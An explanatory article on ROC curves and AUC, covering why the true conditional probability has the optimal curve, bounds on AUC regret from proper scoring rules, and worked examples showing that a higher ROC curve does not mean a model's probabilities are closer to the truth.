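# Does a classifier's ROC curve measure how close it is to the true conditional probabilities?

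## The ROC curve, the true conditional probability and the claim that links them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a numerical score separates two kinds of cases, such as patients with and without a disease. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the curve during the Second World War for detecting enemy objects. Psychologists adopted it to study perception, and physicians adopted it to assess diagnostic tests. It is now routine in weather forecasting, credit scoring and machine learning.

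It is a theorem that no score computed from a given set of measurements has a higher ROC curve than the true probability of the outcome given those measurements. One might infer from this that a model with a higher curve must be closer to the true probability, and then that a learning algorithm should aim for a high curve. Whether either conclusion follows from the theorem depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

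### Scores, thresholds and the curve

Each case has features x, the things known about it (such as age, blood pressure or last year's income), and a label Y, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A score is any number that a model assigns to a case from its features, with higher numbers meaning that a positive label is more likely. It can be a probability or a tally of risk points. To turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, someone picks a threshold c and acts on every case that scores above it.

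Counting correct decisions is a poor way to judge a classifier when one label is rare. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) studied records from a Chinese programme of free pre-pregnancy check-ups, in which doctors' diagnoses of high-risk pregnancy were right about 80% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the births were abnormal, so a rule that called every pregnancy low-risk would have been right 95% of the time without identifying a single high-risk pregnancy.

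Counting each class separately removes the paradox. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that do. The rule that calls every pregnancy low-risk has an FPR of zero, but its TPR is also zero. Each rate is a share within one class, so neither depends on the prevalence π, the share of positive cases in the population.

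Here are seven made-up cases, three positive and four negative, in order of score. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is just below that row's score.

| Case | Score | Label | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | positive | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | negative | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| D | 0.4 | positive | 1 | 1/2 |
| E | 0.4 | negative | 1 | 1/2 |
| F | 0.2 | negative | 1 | 3/4 |
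| G | 0.1 | negative | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. It starts at (0, 0), where no case scores above the threshold, and ends at (1, 1), where every case does. For the cases in the table, the true positive rate reaches 2/3 before the first false positive, case C. Cases D and E have the same score, so no threshold can separate them, and the curve has a sloped segment there. A score with no relation to the label produces the diagonal. A score that ranks every positive case above every negative one produces a curve that goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

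The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Baranovski (2026) defines the AUC this way in *One Curve, Different Weights* and notes that it matches the area when straight lines join the points. The table contains 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one positive and one negative case. Cases A and B each outscore all four negative cases. Case D outscores F and G, ties with E and scores below C. The total is 4 + 4 + 2.5 = 10.5 out of 12, so the AUC is 0.875.

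That calculation used only the order of the scores, so squaring every score in the table or dividing each by ten would not change either rate or the area.

### The true conditional probability

The quantity that a probability model tries to learn is the true conditional probability,

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x),

the probability that the label is positive given the features. If 300 out of every 1,000 people with a particular combination of age, blood pressure and smoking history go on to have a heart attack, then η is 0.3 for each of them.

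That 0.3 depends on which features are used to describe the person. Feng and colleagues consider a doctor who notices a patient's complexion, which the data set does not record. The machine's best possible probability is then an average of the doctor's best possible probabilities over all the complexions found among people with the same recorded features. Both are true conditional probabilities for the same patient and the same outcome, but they differ. The doctor's has the higher ROC curve, provided the doctor uses the extra information correctly. The "highest possible curve" is therefore the highest possible from a given set of features, and a model that uses rich features imperfectly can easily have a higher curve than the true η of a poorer set.

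### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Many models report a probability p̂(x) rather than a bare score. Such a model is calibrated when its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% are positive. Formally, calibration means that p̂ = r, where r = P(Y = 1 | score) is the actual frequency of positives among cases with a given score.

Calibration alone does not show that a model is close to η. The true η is calibrated, but so is a model that gives everyone the prevalence as their probability, like a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

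Closeness does have a direct measure, and it comes from proper scoring rules. These are losses whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The two most common are log loss, which charges −log p̂ when the case turns out positive and −log(1 − p̂) when it turns out negative, and the Brier score, which charges the squared difference between p̂ and the label. Suppose that the true probability is η and the forecaster reports q. The expected Brier score is

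η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q² = η(1 − η) + (q − η)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the label itself, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second is zero only when q = η. Averaged over the population, a model's expected Brier score is thus a fixed minimum plus the mean squared distance between p̂ and η. Log loss splits in the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, in place of the squared distance.

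The lowest possible expected Brier score is unknown in practice, but it is the same for two models evaluated on the same cases, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. The difference between their expected Brier scores therefore equals the difference between their mean squared distances from the true conditional probabilities η. Since the Brier score already compares models on closeness to η, any claim that the ROC curve measures this closeness should be judged against it.

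### A population where everything is known

For example, suppose a single feature x is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and η(x) = x. A case with x = 0.2 has a 20% chance of being positive, a case with x = 0.9 has a 90% chance, and half the population is positive. Suppose also that the model's score is η itself, so the score contains all the information x gives about the class.

By Bayes' rule the density of x among positive cases is 2x, and among negative cases it is 2(1 − x). The rates at threshold c are the areas under these densities to the right of c:

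TPR = 1 − c²

FPR = (1 − c)²

A threshold of one half catches 75% of the positives at the price of 25% of the negatives. To get the curve, write α for the false positive rate, solve for the threshold (c = 1 − √α) and substitute:

TPR = 1 − (1 − √α)² = 2√α − α.

The area under this from 0 to 1 is 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

So a model that outputs η exactly still puts one pair in six in the wrong order. Its expected Brier score is 1/6, compared with 0 for perfect predictions and 1/4 for a model that answers "one half" to every case. Both measures fall short of perfect because the labels remain uncertain even when η is known.

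Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, found the same figures by simulation. He gave each of 100,000 simulated people a risk drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each had an event with exactly that probability. Over 1,000 repetitions the AUC was 0.83 and the Brier score 0.17. He then changed the spread of the risks, still using the true risks as scores. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the risks followed a bell shape around the middle, and rose to 0.93 when they were concentrated near 0 and 1. Medical researchers generally call an AUC above 0.8 good, and some would call 0.67 poor, even though no model could improve on the one that got 0.67 here.

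What an AUC should be compared with, then, is the best value that the features allow. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, work with a formula for it that needs only η:

best AUC = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2π(1 − π)),

where η and η′ belong to two cases drawn independently. In the uniform example the expectation is 1/12 and the denominator 1/2, which gives 5/6 again. A model with an AUC of 0.80 in this population is about 0.03 below the ceiling, where a naive reading would put it 0.20 below. That gap, the AUC of η minus the AUC of the model, is the AUC regret.

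The best achievable AUC depends on the features, even when the labels stay the same. In the same example, suppose a second number u is also drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of x, and a case is positive exactly when u is smaller than x. Given x alone, η is still x. Adding a feature that records whether u is below one half makes half of the cases certain, namely those where x and u lie on opposite sides of one half. For the rest, η is again uniform between 0 and 1. A positive case and a negative case can be misranked only when both are uncertain, which happens for a quarter of such pairs, and one in six of those is misranked. The best AUC therefore rises from 5/6 to 23/24. Adding u itself makes η 0 or 1 for every case and raises the best AUC to 1.

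### Three claims that are easy to run together

The optimality claim is that η has the highest ROC curve of any score based on the same features, meaning that it reaches the largest attainable true positive rate at every false positive rate. Hsu and Lieli (2021) state this in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* and trace it to work on signal detection from the 1970s. The result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical theorem on the most powerful statistical tests.

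In small batches of cases whose labels depend on each other, ranking by the true probabilities may not maximize the expected AUC. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, constructed an example in which a forecaster can raise the expected AUC by quoting probabilities other than the ones he believes. According to a proposition in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), this can happen only with at least four cases and dependent labels. When the labels are independent, ranking by the true probabilities always maximizes the expected AUC.

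The closeness claim is that a model with a higher ROC curve is nearer to η. This does not follow from the optimality of η's curve, because the model with the higher of two curves can still be further from η. Every strictly increasing transformation of η also has the same curve as η, so infinitely many scoring functions are optimal. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) takes the aim of learning to be a ROC curve as close as possible to the optimal one, and explicitly warns that this is a distance between curves and not between scoring functions.

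Applied work is often less careful. Feng and colleagues describe a common practice in studies that compare algorithms with doctors. Researchers plot the doctors' false and true positive rates as a point, find it below the algorithm's curve, and conclude that the algorithm has extracted more from the data. The 2019 paper partly disputes that conclusion, because doctors who know the same probabilities but use different thresholds can also produce a point below the curve.

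The target claim is that ROC criteria are therefore good objectives, both for fitting a model and for choosing among fitted models. A respectable argument for it is that the average vertical gap between a score's curve and the optimal curve shrinks by exactly as much as the AUC grows, so maximising the AUC brings the curve as near as possible to that of η. Whether it also brings the model near to η depends on the closeness claim. Feng and colleagues observe that the curves of imperfect models tend to cross, so a single number is needed to rank them. They write that the sense in which AUC is a better selection criterion than mean squared error, accuracy or entropy "remains to be investigated". They add that if at least one candidate model contains the truth, any of the usual criteria, with a suitable penalty for complexity, will select such a model given enough data, but that if none does,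 the selected model can depend on the criterion even with unlimited data.

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2026) rejects both squared error and the ROC curve as guides to treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs p̂ and η to fall on the same side of the treatment threshold, and if they do, even a large error does the patient no harm. Manski also objects that the ROC curve conditions on whether the patient is ill, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.

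## Why no score has a higher ROC curve than the true conditional probability

No score has a higher ROC curve than the true conditional probability. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied most of the proof of this theorem in 1933, before ROC curves existed.

### The proof from hypothesis testing

Neyman and Pearson studied how to choose between two hypotheses from data. A statistical test is a set of observations that would lead a statistician to reject the starting hypothesis, called the null hypothesis. A good test rarely rejects a true null hypothesis and often rejects a false one. The test's power is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

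A classifier is a test of this kind, applied to one case at a time. The null hypothesis is that the case is negative, and the alternative is that it is positive. The false positive rate is then the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the true positive rate is the power.

Let f₁(x) be the density of the features among positive cases and f₀(x) their density among negative cases. The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is the likelihood ratio. If a blood pressure reading is three times as common among people who go on to have a heart attack as among people who do not, its likelihood ratio is 3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if a rule acts on every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff d, no other rule with the same or a lower false positive rate has a higher true positive rate.

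To prove it, write A for the set of feature values on which the likelihood-ratio rule acts, and B for the set on which some rival rule acts. The quantity f₁(x) − d·f₀(x) is positive everywhere inside A and zero or negative everywhere outside it. Adding it up over A therefore gives the largest total that any set can give, so the total over B is no larger. Over any set, f₁ adds up to the true positive rate and f₀ to the false positive rate, which means that

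TPR(A) − d·FPR(A) ≥ TPR(B) − d·FPR(B),

or, after rearranging,

TPR(A) − TPR(B) ≥ d·[FPR(A) − FPR(B)].

If B has no more false positives than A, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so B's true positive rate cannot be higher than A's. Labelling any kind of case positive adds some true positives and some false positives. With a fixed limit on false positives, a classifier therefore gets the most true positives by starting with the kinds of case that have the highest ratio of true to false positives.

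Bayes' rule connects the likelihood ratio to η. If f(x) is the density of the features in the whole population, then f₁(x) = η(x)f(x)/π and f₀(x) = (1 − η(x))f(x)/(1 − π). Dividing one by the other cancels f(x):

f₁(x)/f₀(x) = [η(x)/(1 − η(x))] × [(1 − π)/π].

The second factor is the same for every case, and the first rises with η, so sorting cases by likelihood ratio is the same as sorting them by η. Feng and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio is above d exactly when η is above c = dπ/(1 − π + dπ). With a prevalence of 5%, for example, a person whose η is 10% has a likelihood ratio of (1/9) × 19, or about 2.1.

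Any score combined with any threshold is a rule based on x, so it can serve as B. A flow chart or a committee of doctors who see only x can also serve as B. None of them can produce a point above the ROC curve of η.

### The proof from costs

Suppose that each false positive costs C_FP and each missed positive costs C_FN. For a case with probability η, acting has an expected cost of (1 − η)C_FP and doing nothing has an expected cost of ηC_FN. Acting is cheaper when

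η > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever η is above 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. How bad each error is affects only the cutoff, and no other function of the features would ever lead to better decisions than η. Hsu and Lieli describe this as a separation between the information available to a forecaster, which η contains, and the use of that information, which depends on the user's preferences.

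The average cost per case depends on a rule only through its two rates:

π·C_FN·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·C_FP·FPR.

Each cutoff on η strictly between 0 and 1 is the best one for some pair of losses for false positives and false negatives. With those losses, thresholding η at that cutoff makes the decision with the lowest expected loss in every case. Another score with the same false positive rate and a higher true positive rate would have a lower average loss, which is impossible. This argument applies to every such cutoff, so it covers the whole curve.

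Proposition 1 of Hsu and Lieli is a version of this for models with adjustable parameters, such as logistic regression. They assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces η exactly. At every cutoff c, that setting maximises (1 − c)π·TPR − c(1 − π)·FPR and gives the highest true positive rate available at its false positive rate. Without the assumption, the best setting can vary with the cutoff.

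The cost argument also requires the costs to be the same for every case. A doctor who thinks a missed diagnosis is worse in a young patient than in an old one should use a lower cutoff for the young. Feng and colleagues prove that a decision maker whose cutoff varies with the features falls below the optimal curve. The doctor's decisions may still be the best possible given her costs, because the true positive rate counts every missed patient equally.

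The cutoff on η doesn't include the prevalence π because η already takes it into account. A cutoff on the likelihood ratio has to include it, so the ratio must exceed [(1 − π)/π] × [C_FP/C_FN]. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which raises the cutoff for searching a bag, but missing one is a disaster, which lowers it. If one bag in a million contained a bomb and a miss were a million times as bad as a needless search, the two factors would cancel and the cutoff would be about 1.

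### The proof from pairs

The AUC has a proof of its own that does without thresholds. Take two independent cases, one with η = 0.3 and the other with η = 0.2. The chance that the 0.3 case is positive and the 0.2 case negative is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Ranking the 0.3 case higher is therefore right more often than it is wrong. For any two cases with probabilities η and η′, the difference between these chances is

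η(1 − η′) − η′(1 − η) = η − η′,

so putting the case with the higher η first is always the better bet. The AUC counts only pairs with one positive and one negative case, and η orders every such pair in the way that is most likely to be correct. No score can have a higher AUC.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2018), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, reach this result by treating ranking as classification of pairs of cases. The best rule for a pair is to choose the more probable order. With more general labels, there may be no single score that reproduces all these choices, but with positive and negative labels η does, as does any increasing function of it.

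Their formulas also give the best possible AUC in terms of how far apart the probabilities are:

best AUC = 1/2 + E|η − η′| / (4π(1 − π)).

The expectation is Gini's mean difference, a classical measure of spread that equals the average gap in η between two randomly chosen cases. When η is uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/3 and the formula gives 5/6, as before. The formula also explains why the AUC fell in van Dalen's simulations when the risks clustered around the middle.

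The pairwise proof is weaker than the other two because it shows only that the area under the curve is as large as possible, while they show that the curve is as high as possible at each false positive rate. It also assumes independent labels, so Byrne's example does not contradict it.

### The slope of the optimal curve

Suppose that the threshold on η moves down slightly from c, which brings in a small share m of the population. These new cases all have an η close to c, so a share c of them are positive. They add mc/π to the true positive rate and m(1 − c)/(1 − π) to the false positive rate. The slope of the curve at that point is the ratio of the two additions:

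slope = [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − π)/π].

This slope is the likelihood ratio of the cases at the threshold. The threshold c falls as the curve moves to the right, so the slope falls too and the optimal curve is concave. In the population where η is uniform, a threshold of 0.9 gives a false positive rate of 0.01, a true positive rate of 0.19 and a slope of 9. The slope is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1/9 at 0.1.

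A decision maker can also use the slope to choose the best point on the curve. Combinations of the two rates that have the same average cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π)C_FP/(πC_FN). The average cost is lowest where the curve has that slope, which is again the point where c = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

For scores other than η, the ROC curve is not always concave. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that a score's population curve is concave exactly when r, the actual frequency of positives among cases with a given score, never falls as the score rises. If the population curve is not concave, then some cases with higher scores are less likely to be positive than some cases with lower scores. The same conclusion doesn't follow for curves from small samples, which are nearly always jagged.

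This can happen with ordinary measurements. Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy people, and with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in sick people. High readings suggest illness, and so do very low ones, because the marker varies more in the sick. A reading of −3 is about six times as common among the sick as among the healthy, while a reading of 1 is slightly less common among the sick. A doctor who treats everyone with a reading above −2 treats 98% of the healthy and only 93% of the sick, which is worse than choosing people at random. Ranking people by η puts both extremes near the top and removes the dent in the ROC curve. According to Gneiting and Vogel, the usual model with a normal distribution in each class has a concave curve only when the two standard deviations are equal.

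However, a concave ROC curve is not always the highest possible. If the risk of a disease rises steadily with age, age alone has a concave curve, but a score that also uses blood pressure may have a higher one.

### When many cases share the same probability

When the features are a few yes-or-no answers, η takes only a few values, so thresholds on it give only a few points on the ROC curve. Here are 1,000 made-up people in three groups, where half of the people are positive.

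| Group | People | η | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 0.8 | 200 | 50 |
| Middle | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 250 |
| Low | 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 200 |

Acting on the high group gives a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.4. Acting on the middle group as well raises these to 0.6 and 0.9. Someone who can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.35 has no threshold that produces it.

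One solution is to act on the high group and a random half of the middle group. The half group adds 125 positives and 125 negatives, giving a false positive rate of 0.35 and a true positive rate of 0.65. This point lies on the line between the points for the two thresholds, and changing the fraction chosen from the middle group moves it along that line. The curve consists of three straight segments with slopes 4, 1 and 1/4, which are the likelihood ratios of the three groups.

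Random choice gives another proof that the optimal ROC curve is concave. By flipping a weighted coin to choose between two rules, a decision maker can reach any point on the line segment between their ROC points, so the highest attainable curve never falls below a segment joining two of its points. Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, include such coin flips in the definition of the optimal curve, which makes it continuous and concave whatever the distribution of the features.

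Randomising helps only with ties in η. Feng and colleagues show that if a threshold on η can produce a given false positive rate, no randomised rule does better than that threshold at that rate, because the random draw carries no information about the label.

Flipping a coin is often unnecessary. Liu and Zhu's *On the consistent estimation of optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) curve* defines the optimal curve as the set of points that no classifier can beat on one rate without doing worse on the other. Earlier definitions usually assumed that both the features and η(x) vary continuously, but Theorem 1 in the paper assumes this only of the features. If the people in the middle group differ in some continuous measurement, such as height, then acting on the taller half has the same effect as flipping a coin, because everyone in the group has an η of 0.5.

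The theorem also gives the height of the curve at a false positive rate α above zero. Let c be the lowest cutoff for which the rule "η above c" has a false positive rate of at most α, and call the rates of this rule FPR_c and TPR_c. What remains of the allowance, α − FPR_c, goes to cases with η exactly equal to c, and each unit of it buys true positives at the rate given by the slope:

height = TPR_c + (α − FPR_c) × [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − π)/π].

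For the three groups and α = 0.35, the cutoff is 0.5 and the height is 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. (The formula printed in the paper has two terms swapped and would give −0.1 here.) At α = 0 the height is the share of positive cases for which η is exactly 1, since acting on those produces no false positives. Liu and Zhu prove that the curve is continuous, concave and strictly increasing until the rule acts on every case with η above zero. After that, the true positive rate stays at 1.

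### What an extra feature does to the curve

Adding a new feature z cannot lower the optimal ROC curve at any false positive rate, because any rule that uses only x is still available as a rule that ignores z.

The best possible ROC curve rises if z changes anyone's η, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose that a second test divides the middle group into 250 people with an η of 0.8 and 250 with an η of 0.2, which brings the total at each of these values to 500. At a false positive rate of 0.2, the best true positive rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the best AUC rises from 0.725 to 0.80. The old and new curves are the same below a false positive rate of 0.1 and above 0.6.

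Adding any feature z that changes η for more than a negligible share of people must raise the curve somewhere. Hajek and Kang show that the optimal curve determines the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio in each class. Together with the prevalence, this determines the distribution of η. Each person's old η is the average of the new η over the possible values of z, and averaging unequal numbers narrows their distribution. The old and new η therefore have different distributions, so their curves differ. Since the new curve is nowhere lower, it must be higher somewhere.

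*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to measure how much a feature matters. It subtracts the best AUC (or another measure of predictive power) attainable without the feature from the best attainable with all the features. The difference is never negative, and it depends on the population, not on how well a particular algorithm uses the feature. An algorithm may make little use of a valuable feature, or use it so badly that adding it lowers the algorithm's ROC curve.

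### From radar receivers to risk scores

After the Second World War, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how radar and sonar operators pick out weak signals from noise. Acoustics Today (2015) credits W. W. Peterson, Ted Birdsall and others there with developing the theory of signal detection. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considered an observer who watches a varying voltage for a set time and must decide whether it contains a signal. Engineers had proposed several definitions of the best receiver, including one based on Neyman and Pearson's work. The paper showed that a receiver whose output is the likelihood ratio is best under all of them. The observer then only has to choose an operating level, and the paper used ROC curves to show the consequences of each choice.

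David Green and John Swets applied signal detection theory to psychology. In a common psychology experiment, a listener hears two intervals, only one of which contains a signal, and says which one it was. Green and Swets proved in their 1966 book that the share of correct answers equals the area under the ROC curve. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions (Acoustics Today, 2021). Hsu and Lieli credit Egan's 1975 book on signal detection with an earlier form of their proposition. Egan also discussed why concavity matters.

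Medical statisticians reached the result through cancer screening, where no single blood marker was accurate enough to use alone. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, showed that the best way to combine several markers is the risk score, the probability of disease given all of them, because its ROC curve is "maximized at every point". They argued from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, without specifying how serious each of the two errors is. They concluded that standard regression methods for yes-or-no outcomes can give suitable relative weights for the markers, at least in large samples. The regression model must also be flexible enough to represent the risk score or some increasing function of it.

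## What a score's ROC curve reveals about its distance from the truth

McIntosh and Pepe could use any increasing function of the risk score in place of the risk score, because both have the same ROC curve. But an increasing function of η can be very far from η. To test whether a higher curve means a model is closer to η, we can start with what a score loses by putting cases in the wrong order, since only that can lower its curve.

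### The price of a misordered pair

Take the two cases with η = 0.3 and η = 0.2 again. A score that ranks the 0.2 case higher gives up a 0.10 chance of ordering the pair correctly, which is the difference between the two values of η. A score that ties them gives up half of that. To get the AUC regret, average these losses over all pairs of independent cases and divide by 2π(1 − π), the chance that a pair contains one positive and one negative case:

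AUC regret = E[m × |η − η′|] / (2π(1 − π)),

where m is 1 if the score misorders the pair, 1/2 if it ties the pair and 0 if it orders the pair correctly. Clémençon and colleagues derived the formula for misordered pairs, and Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, adapted it to ties.

The score affects this formula only through how it ranks the cases. Ranking two cases in the wrong order lowers the AUC more when their η values are further apart. If η is uniform between 0 and 1, reversing the correct order of the cases with η between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the population, lowers the AUC by only 0.005. Moving the tenth of the population with the highest η to the bottom of the ranking lowers it by 0.18.

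### The gap at a single false positive rate

A similar formula gives the vertical gap between the optimal curve and a score's curve at any false positive rate α. Let A be the set of cases that the best rule acts on, those with η above some cutoff q, and let B be the set that the score's rule acts on at the same false positive rate. A case is wrongly sorted if it belongs to exactly one of these sets.

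The quantity η − q can be rewritten as (1 − q)η − q(1 − η). Add it up over A and subtract the total over B. The first term yields (1 − q)π times the difference in true positive rates, and the second yields q(1 − π) times the difference in false positive rates, which is zero. Cases that belong to both sets cancel. Cases only in A have η above q, and cases only in B have η at or below q, so each wrongly sorted case contributes |η − q| to the result. Hence

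gap at α = E[|η − q| × w] / (π(1 − q)),

where w is 1 for wrongly sorted cases and 0 for all others.

Here are 1,000 made-up people in five equal groups, half of them positive.

| Group | η | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 180 | 20 |
| B | 0.7 | 140 | 60 |
| C | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0.3 | 60 | 140 |
| E | 0.1 | 20 | 180 |

Suppose a clinic can tolerate 160 false positives, a false positive rate of 0.32. The best rule acts on everyone in groups A and B and on a random 160 of the 200 people in group C. It finds 400 of the 500 positives, a true positive rate of 0.80, and its cutoff q is 0.5.

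A score that puts groups A and D at the top finds only 240 positives at the same false positive rate, a true positive rate of 0.48. It wrongly leaves out group B and includes group D. Each is a fifth of the population and 0.2 away from the cutoff, so the expectation is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives a gap of 0.32, which matches 0.80 − 0.48. Its treatment of group C doesn't affect the gap, because people in that group are exactly at the cutoff.

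In *Ranking the Best Instances*, Clémençon and Vayatis (2019) consider a user who can act on a fixed number of cases, whatever the false positive rate. With 400 appointments, the clinic should see groups A and B, which contain 320 positives. A score that picks A and D instead misses 80 more positives and produces 80 more false alarms. Their formula for the extra errors is 2E[|η − q| × w], with the sets A and B now equal in size. Here it gives 0.16, or 160 per 1,000 people.

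*Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (2026) computes the gap as the share of positives in the optimal region minus the share in the region that the algorithm selects. One of its propositions guarantees only that the algorithm orders two cases correctly when their values of η differ by enough, which is all the curve requires.

### Why accurate probabilities guarantee a good curve

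Suppose that a model reports probabilities p̂ and puts a case with η = 0.6 no higher than a case with η = 0.4. It must have underestimated the first or overestimated the second, and the two errors must add up to at least 0.2. In general, if η is larger than η′ but p̂ is no larger than p̂′, then

η − η′ ≤ |p̂ − η| + |p̂′ − η′|.

Every misordered or tied pair thus costs at most the sum of the model's errors on its two members. Putting this into the formula for AUC regret gives

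AUC regret ≤ E|p̂ − η| / (π(1 − π)).

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a model whose probabilities are off by 0.01 on average has an AUC within 0.04 of the best possible.

The guarantee gets weaker as positive cases get rarer, and no proof could fully avoid this, because a model can then have a tiny error and still rank cases badly. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, with an η of 0.1% for half the population and 1.9% for the other half. A model that predicts 1% for everyone is off by 0.9 percentage points for each person, so its mean squared error is less than 0.0001. But it can't tell the two halves apart, so its AUC is 0.5, while the best possible is about 0.73.

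Agarwal extends the bound from average errors to proper scoring rules. Call a loss λ-strongly proper if reporting q when the truth is η adds at least (λ/2)(η − q)² to the expected loss. For the Brier score the added loss is exactly (η − q)², so λ is 2. For log loss (with natural logarithms) λ is 4. A model's excess loss is its expected loss minus the lowest possible, and for any strongly proper loss

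AUC regret ≤ √(2 × excess loss / λ) / (π(1 − π)).

The proof adds two short steps to the previous bound. The average error is never larger than the root mean squared error, and strong properness limits the mean squared error to 2/λ times the excess loss. Earlier bounds of this kind used versions of the loss reweighted by the prevalence, which is unknown during training. Agarwal's bounds apply to the ordinary losses that people minimise, such as log loss in logistic regression.

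These bounds are often very loose. Take a model for the uniform population that rounds η to one of four values, reporting 1/8 for everyone with x below 1/4, then 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 for the next three quarters. Its mean squared error is 1/192, or about 0.005. Agarwal's bound allows it an AUC regret of up to 0.29. The only pairs it gets wrong are ties within the same quarter. Two random cases fall in the same quarter a quarter of the time, and their values of η then differ by 1/12 on average, so the AUC regret is

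(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/12) / (1/2) = 1/48,

or about 0.02. The model's AUC is 0.8125, against 0.8333 for η. With k steps in place of four, the mean squared error is 1/(12k²) and the AUC regret is 1/(3k²), exactly four times as large. In this family of models, the regret shrinks in proportion to the squared error and not to its square root.

This is because a small error can swap only cases with nearly equal η, and such swaps add little to the excess loss. When η is spread out, there are also few such pairs. For populations of this kind, Agarwal uses a result from Clémençon and Robbiano to tighten the bound. The tighter bound requires that the share of cases with η within t of any given value be at most a constant times tᵃ, for some a between 0 and 1. The exponent on the excess loss then rises from 1/2 to (1 + a)/(2 + a), which approaches 2/3 as a approaches 1. The uniform population satisfies the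 condition for every a below 1.

### Perfect curves with wrong probabilities

The guarantee does not work in reverse. AUC regret is zero exactly when the score correctly orders every pair with different values of η (ignoring pairs with zero probability). This means η must be a nondecreasing function of the score, but it does not otherwise restrict the numbers the score assigns.

*Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) describes the scores with the highest curve as the strictly increasing transformations of η. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* gives a slightly larger set, because it allows a score to put cases with the same η in any order. In the earlier example with three groups, a score could rank cases within the middle group by height and still have the optimal curve.

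In the uniform population, x² and √x are both increasing functions of η = x. Both have the optimal curve and an AUC of 5/6. Read as probabilities, they are poor. A person whose true risk is 50% gets 25% from x² and 71% from √x. For x², the mean squared error is

1/5 − 2/4 + 1/3 = 1/30,

and √x has the same error. The four-step model is more than six times closer to η, but its curve is lower.

| Model | AUC | Mean squared error | Excess log loss |
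|---|---|---|---|
| x (the truth) | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.114 |
| √x | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| four steps | 0.8125 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 1/2 for everyone | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| x/100 | 0.833 | 0.327 | 2.05 |

The ROC curve of x² meets that of the four-step model at the corners and at the three points where the steps change, and it is higher everywhere else. So the closeness claim fails even when one curve is nowhere below the other. In the last two rows, a model that reports a hundredth of the true probability has the best possible ROC curve, but in mean squared error it is nearly four times as far from η as a model that ignores x.

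Clémençon and Vayatis remark that the closer a scoring function is to η, the higher its ROC curve. This can be right only if "closer" refers to how the function orders the cases. If it refers to the probabilities, the comparison of x² with the four-step model contradicts the remark.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the reported probabilities to make decisions. Suppose a doctor should treat every patient whose risk is above 50%. If she relies on the four-step model's probabilities, she treats exactly the right people. With x² she treats only those with a true risk above 71%, so she fails to treat the fifth of the population whose risk is between 50% and 71%. With √x she treats everyone above 25%, so she treats a quarter of the population unnecessarily. A different threshold would fix both models (0.25 for x² and 0.71 for √x), and the optimal curve guarantees that such a threshold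 exists. But the curve doesn't show which score corresponds to a 50% risk. Finding that score requires recalibration, using data on how often people with each score turn out positive.

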